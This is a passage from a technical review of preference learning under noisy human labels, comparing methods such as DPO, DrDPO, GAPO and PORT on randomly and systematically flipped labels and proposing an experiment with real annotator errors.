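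In the tests of Advise, setting C somewhat above its true value did no harm and even helped. This seems to contradict the advice above, but Advise gives every label the same weight, so a higher C only makes the learner confident sooner, without giving extra weight to a slip on an obvious choice.

Ghosal and colleagues then made the simulated people systematically biased. Some undervalued later rewards, some paid attention only to the most intense moments, some overestimated the chance of a good outcome, and some overestimated the chance of a bad one. The learner had no model of these biases and could only adjust the coefficient. When it learned from demonstrations, adjusting the coefficient helped with the first two biases and made no difference for optimism and pessimism. Even where adjusting helped, the learner often did much worse than one given the exact bias.

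The researchers' explanation is that short-sighted people looked about equally noisy whatever the reward, so a coefficient measured on one task could be used on the next. For optimists, the best coefficient varied with the reward. Some strong biases also left little information about the reward in people's behaviour. When people were extremely short-sighted, nearly all candidate rewards explained their behaviour equally well, and no value of the coefficient could recover the lost information.

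A small study of seven volunteers supports fitting the coefficient. Each volunteer gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, and the learner used four of the rewards for calibration and the fifth for testing. Fitting helped with demonstrations, where the controls were deliberately slippery, but made little difference to comparisons, where the volunteers were nearly perfect. Fitting helped most when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to ask for.

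A low guess at people's reliability is safer for interpreting answers the learner already has, but it can lead the learner to waste its budget for new questions. In one simulation, people were very unreliable at demonstrations (a coefficient of 0.1) and very reliable at comparisons (10). A learner that assumed 1 for both underrated the comparisons and so asked the wrong questions.

The most useful result for choosing between a crude error model and none is that the coefficient's default value did badly, because anyone who "leaves errors unmodelled" by omitting the coefficient is using that default. But the better value came from people pursuing assigned goals, and an annotation project can only imitate that setup by asking questions whose answers it already knows.

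### Tests on language models

Recent papers on language models compare methods after flipping some of the labels. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) presents GAPO, a method that makes no estimate of how often or why labels are wrong. For each batch of comparisons, GAPO shifts the policy slightly in the direction that most shrinks the average lead of the winners over the losers. It then gives less weight to the pairs whose lead shrank most, on the idea that a preference that weakens sharply after a small change in the policy is not a safe basis for a large update.

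They trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons after flipping some labels, either at random or based on length, so that the shorter response tended to be labeled as preferred. The table shows how often each trained model ranked a test pair the same way as the pair's label.

| Flips | Method | None added | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | DPO | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
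| Random | DrDPO | 66.2% | 65.4% | 64.2% | 62.7% | 58.8% |
| Random | GAPO | 66.8% | 65.6% | 64.9% | 62.8% | 59.8% |
| By length | DPO | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| By length | DrDPO | 66.2% | 62.1% | 49.2% | 48.3% | 44.9% |
| By length | GAPO | 66.8% | 63.3% | 58.3% | 56.6% | 52.0% |

The pattern of label flips matters more than the choice of method. Ordinary DPO lost less than half a point with 20% random flips, but nine points with 20% length-based flips. DrDPO handled random flips well but did worse than DPO, and worse than chance, with 20% length-based flips. A method designed for one kind of error can therefore do worse than a method with no protection when another kind occurs.

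DrDPO has no model of how people err and belongs with the methods that try to withstand errors without describing them, although Cho and colleagues present this result as a failure of explicit noise modelling. The comparison under length-based flips doesn't include the corrected loss or any other method with a flip rate. It shows that one method without an error model can fail where another degrades more slowly, but it doesn't test whether a wrong error model does worse than none.

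GAPO's advantage is also smaller than the paper suggests. With random flips it led DrDPO by 0.1 to 1.0 points, and with 40% length-based flips it only tied with DPO. In a second test, on Mistral-7B with 20% random flips, the length-corrected win rates were 27.8% for GAPO, 27.4% for DrDPO and 25.1% for SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. Without added flips, GAPO had scored 35.7% and SimPO 32.1%. The flips therefore lowered GAPO's score by about eight points and SimPO's by seven, so GAPO was no more resistant to the noise than SimPO, although it scored higher both with and without the flips.

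The weights support the same conclusion. At the end of the first epoch, flipped pairs had weights 16.9% smaller on average than correct pairs. If 20% of the pairs are flipped, their share of the total weight falls to about 17%. Such a small change can hardly protect a model from errors by itself.

*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes methods with an error model. Its own method, also called PORT, gives each word position in a comparison a separate weight. A position counts for less if the policy gives the losing response's word an unusually high probability compared with the winning response's word. The team trained two language models after flipping 30% of the labels at random and used GPT to judge the answers.

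| Method | Treatment of errors | Llama-2-7B wins | Qwen3-4B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No allowance beyond Bradley–Terry | 56.8% | 46.3% |
| DPO with label smoothing | Treats every label as slightly uncertain | 60.5% | 46.9% |
| DPO with the corrected loss | Constant flip rate | 62.1% | 50.4% |
| DrDPO | Guards against changes in the data | 61.6% | 52.5% |
| SamS | Selects which samples to train on | 64.8% | 53.8% |
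| PORT | Weights each word position | 67.6% | 53.6% |

Here the error model clearly helped. The corrected loss added about four or five points to ordinary DPO, as it should when the errors are exactly the kind it assumes. More surprisingly, methods that don't estimate a flip rate did even better under these same conditions. This may be because the corrected loss has large swings, since it pushes hard on every label, including the flipped ones.

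PORT's margin needs a further check because its settings give every word position a weight between about 1.1 and 2.0, which increases all the gaps as well as adjusting their relative importance. Ordinary DPO with its penalty strength λ raised by half would be a useful control, since it would have much the same overall scale but make no attempt to find errors.

Zhu and colleagues also compared random flips with flips that are more likely when two responses have similar rewards, both at a noise level of 40%. Ordinary DPO performed about the same under both, winning 53.4% of comparisons with random flips and 53.5% with reward-dependent flips. PORT fell from 65.9% to 62.5%, DrDPO from 61.8% to 58.5% and SamS from 60.1% to 57.0%, though all three still beat DPO. The comparison omits the corrected loss, so it doesn't show how much assuming a constant flip rate hurts performance when the true rate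 varies.

In their theory, this kind of reweighting brings no benefit if people's errors follow a Bradley–Terry model with the same scale as the policy's own preferences. The noise and the model's uncertainty then cancel, and ordinary DPO already has the right error model. If people are noisier than that, reweighting can help. With random flips, it helps only after the policy has learned to separate most correct pairs. For a flip rate of 30%, the policy's average probability for the wrong answer must first fall below 30%. Before that point, reducing the weight of a pair removes more good information than bad.

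### How far plain training gets

There would be a strong case for doing nothing about feedback errors if ordinary training withstood them. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) gives conditions under which it does. The paper studies DPO and two related losses after a limited number of training steps, before the network has had time to memorise individual labels. In its mathematical model, examples with opposite correct answers form two clusters in the network's internal representation.

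If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the trained model makes almost no mistakes on new examples until the flip rate is close to one half. How close depends on a term that shrinks roughly like √(ln N / N), where N is the number of examples. For a flip rate of e, the amount of data needed grows at least in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2e)², the same factor as in the error bounds for the corrected loss. The correction removes a bias in the size of the gaps, but it can't recover the information lost to the flips.

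Im and Li tested the prediction on sets of statements that express or reject a particular attitude. Llama-3.1-8B placed the two kinds of statement about 18 units apart for one attitude and about 5 for another. As the flip rate rose, accuracy soon began to fall for the second attitude but held for longer for the first. The separation also depends on the model. It was smaller in a smaller Llama model, where flipped labels reduced accuracy more, and larger in a version already trained to follow instructions, where they reduced it less. Engineers could measure the separation before training, and Im and Li suggest saving robust methods for data where it is small.

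The theory covers two kinds of error: flips at a constant rate, and flips that are more likely when the right answer is less clear-cut. Im and Li also expect it to extend to flip rates that vary from example to example, with the average rate replacing e. But the average can't be enough when the flips follow a feature such as length. In the GAPO tests, DPO scored 62.9% with 20% of labels flipped at random, but 54.3% with 20% flipped by length.

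Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a test with much more data in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. In place of human annotators, a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of these labels and used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses. The improvement, measured by the large model, grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. They then drew the labels from a Bradley–Terry model instead, which made 33.6% of them differ from the noiseless labels. The same curve still fitted well. With the smallest reward model, it explained 95% of the variation, compared with 99% before.

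The study shows that averaging works at scale when the assumptions hold, but not that a third of the labels can be wrong without much loss. The fit leaves the height and slope of the curve free, so the curve would still fit if the gains were much smaller at every size. The flips also came from the same formula as the training loss, so the reward models had a correct error model. And Bradley–Terry errors fall mostly on near-ties, where picking the wrong response does little harm. Aouad and colleagues name human preferences as a next step.

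### The trouble with made-up mistakes

Almost all of this evidence comes from errors that researchers inserted, because they can count mistakes only if they know the right answers. But the rule they choose for inserting errors often matches the assumptions of one of the methods being compared. For example, the corrected loss did best in its own paper's film-review test, which used constant-rate flips, and FA-DPO was far ahead on flips generated from the same kinds of features that it uses to detect them.

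*B-Pref* (2021), the benchmark whose learner has no information about its teacher's faults, was an attempt to make simulated teachers more varied. Its teachers compare clips of simulated robots by the task's built-in reward, and the researchers can adjust several faults:

- A rationality coefficient makes the teacher less reliable on close pairs.
- A discount makes her give more weight to the end of a clip than to the beginning.
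- A constant flip rate adds slips that have nothing to do with the clips.
- She can skip a pair if neither clip is good enough, or call two clips equal if their rewards are close.

Testing a method against several faults is better than using a single flip rate, because a method tuned to one fault is also tested on the others. But the simulated teachers still have a fixed reward and a right answer to every question. They don't get tired during a session, hold false beliefs that spoil every comparison on one subject, or want different things from one another. A method that does well on all the faults can handle a forgetful or imprecise teacher, but the test leaves out most of what makes real feedback hard to use.

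Adding flips to human data creates a different problem, because that data already contains errors. Im and Li cite estimates that 25–30% of the labels in Anthropic's dialogue dataset are noisy. If 25% are wrong, flipping 20% of all labels at random raises the share of wrong labels to 35%, and flipping 40% raises it to 45%. The column for no added flips in the GAPO table is therefore not a clean baseline. The test labels are noisy too, so at that 25% rate a model that judged every pair correctly would agree with only 75% of them. A method that learned the annotators' shared mistakes could score higher than one that avoided them.

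When researchers left the human errors as they were, the benefits of modelling them were smaller and less consistent. Compared with ordinary DPO, the corrected loss gained two to five points on the dialogue data, and FA-DPO gained almost nothing. Ghosal and colleagues saw a benefit only where their volunteers found the task difficult. The clearest gain came from I-SABL, which models what a teacher means by staying silent, something people were actually doing. The per-comparison corrections of Bukharin and colleagues, which use no formula for how errors arise, gained about four points on human data. These differences are too small, and the experiments too dissimilar, to rank error models against their alternatives.

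My reading of the numbers would change if the errors in real datasets turned out to resemble one of the artificial patterns.

Randomly scattered labeling mistakes hardly hurt training without an error model, so modeling them with a constant flip rate, which assumes every label is equally likely to be reversed, adds little. Mistakes that cluster on long answers or on one subject do real harm, but a constant flip rate can't describe them.

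### An experiment that would decide it

A decisive test would use annotators' own mistakes instead of deliberately flipped labels, on questions whose correct answers can be found afterwards. Annotators could compare short runnable programs, or answers to factual questions, at normal speed and for normal pay. A separate panel with more time and access to references would determine the correct answer for a set of test pairs.

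The researchers would then train the same language model in several ways, with the same total budget for each:

1. Ordinary DPO on one label per pair.
2. The corrected loss with one flip rate, estimated from a small share of repeated questions, and again with half and double that rate.
3. A model in which the flip rate depends on the length and closeness of the responses.
4. A filter or a reweighting method such as GAPO, with no flip rate.
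5. Ordinary DPO on a third as many pairs, with three annotators for each and a majority vote.

Comparing the first two would answer the main question. The estimate from repeated questions would be wrong in a realistic way, because it misses every false belief an annotator holds consistently. The halved and doubled rates would show how much the exact rate matters.

The fifth option is included because buying more judgements may be simpler than modelling them, and a rough calculation suggests that it would sacrifice little improvement. Suppose a project can afford 300,000 labels, and 20% are random slips. By the 1 / (1 − 2e)² rule, labelling 300,000 pairs once each is worth about 108,000 clean labels. Labelling 100,000 pairs three times each and taking the majority vote gives an error rate of 10.4%, which is worth about 63,000 clean labels. New pairs are therefore the better purchase if the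 errors are random slips. But if improvement follows √(ln M), the difference is only about 8% of what Aouad and colleagues' curve gains between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In return, the project learns which pairs divide its annotators, though it still wouldn't detect a mistake that all three share.

Distinguishing win rates of 60% and 62% with a margin of two standard errors would require about 4,800 independent test comparisons per method. Each method should also be trained several times, since results in this field often vary by a percentage point or two between runs. The researchers should report accuracy separately for the subjects on which annotators made the same mistake, because an average over all subjects could hide the errors on which the methods differ. At 50 cents a label, 30,000 training labels would cost $15,000, and the careful answers for the test pairs would probably cost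 more.
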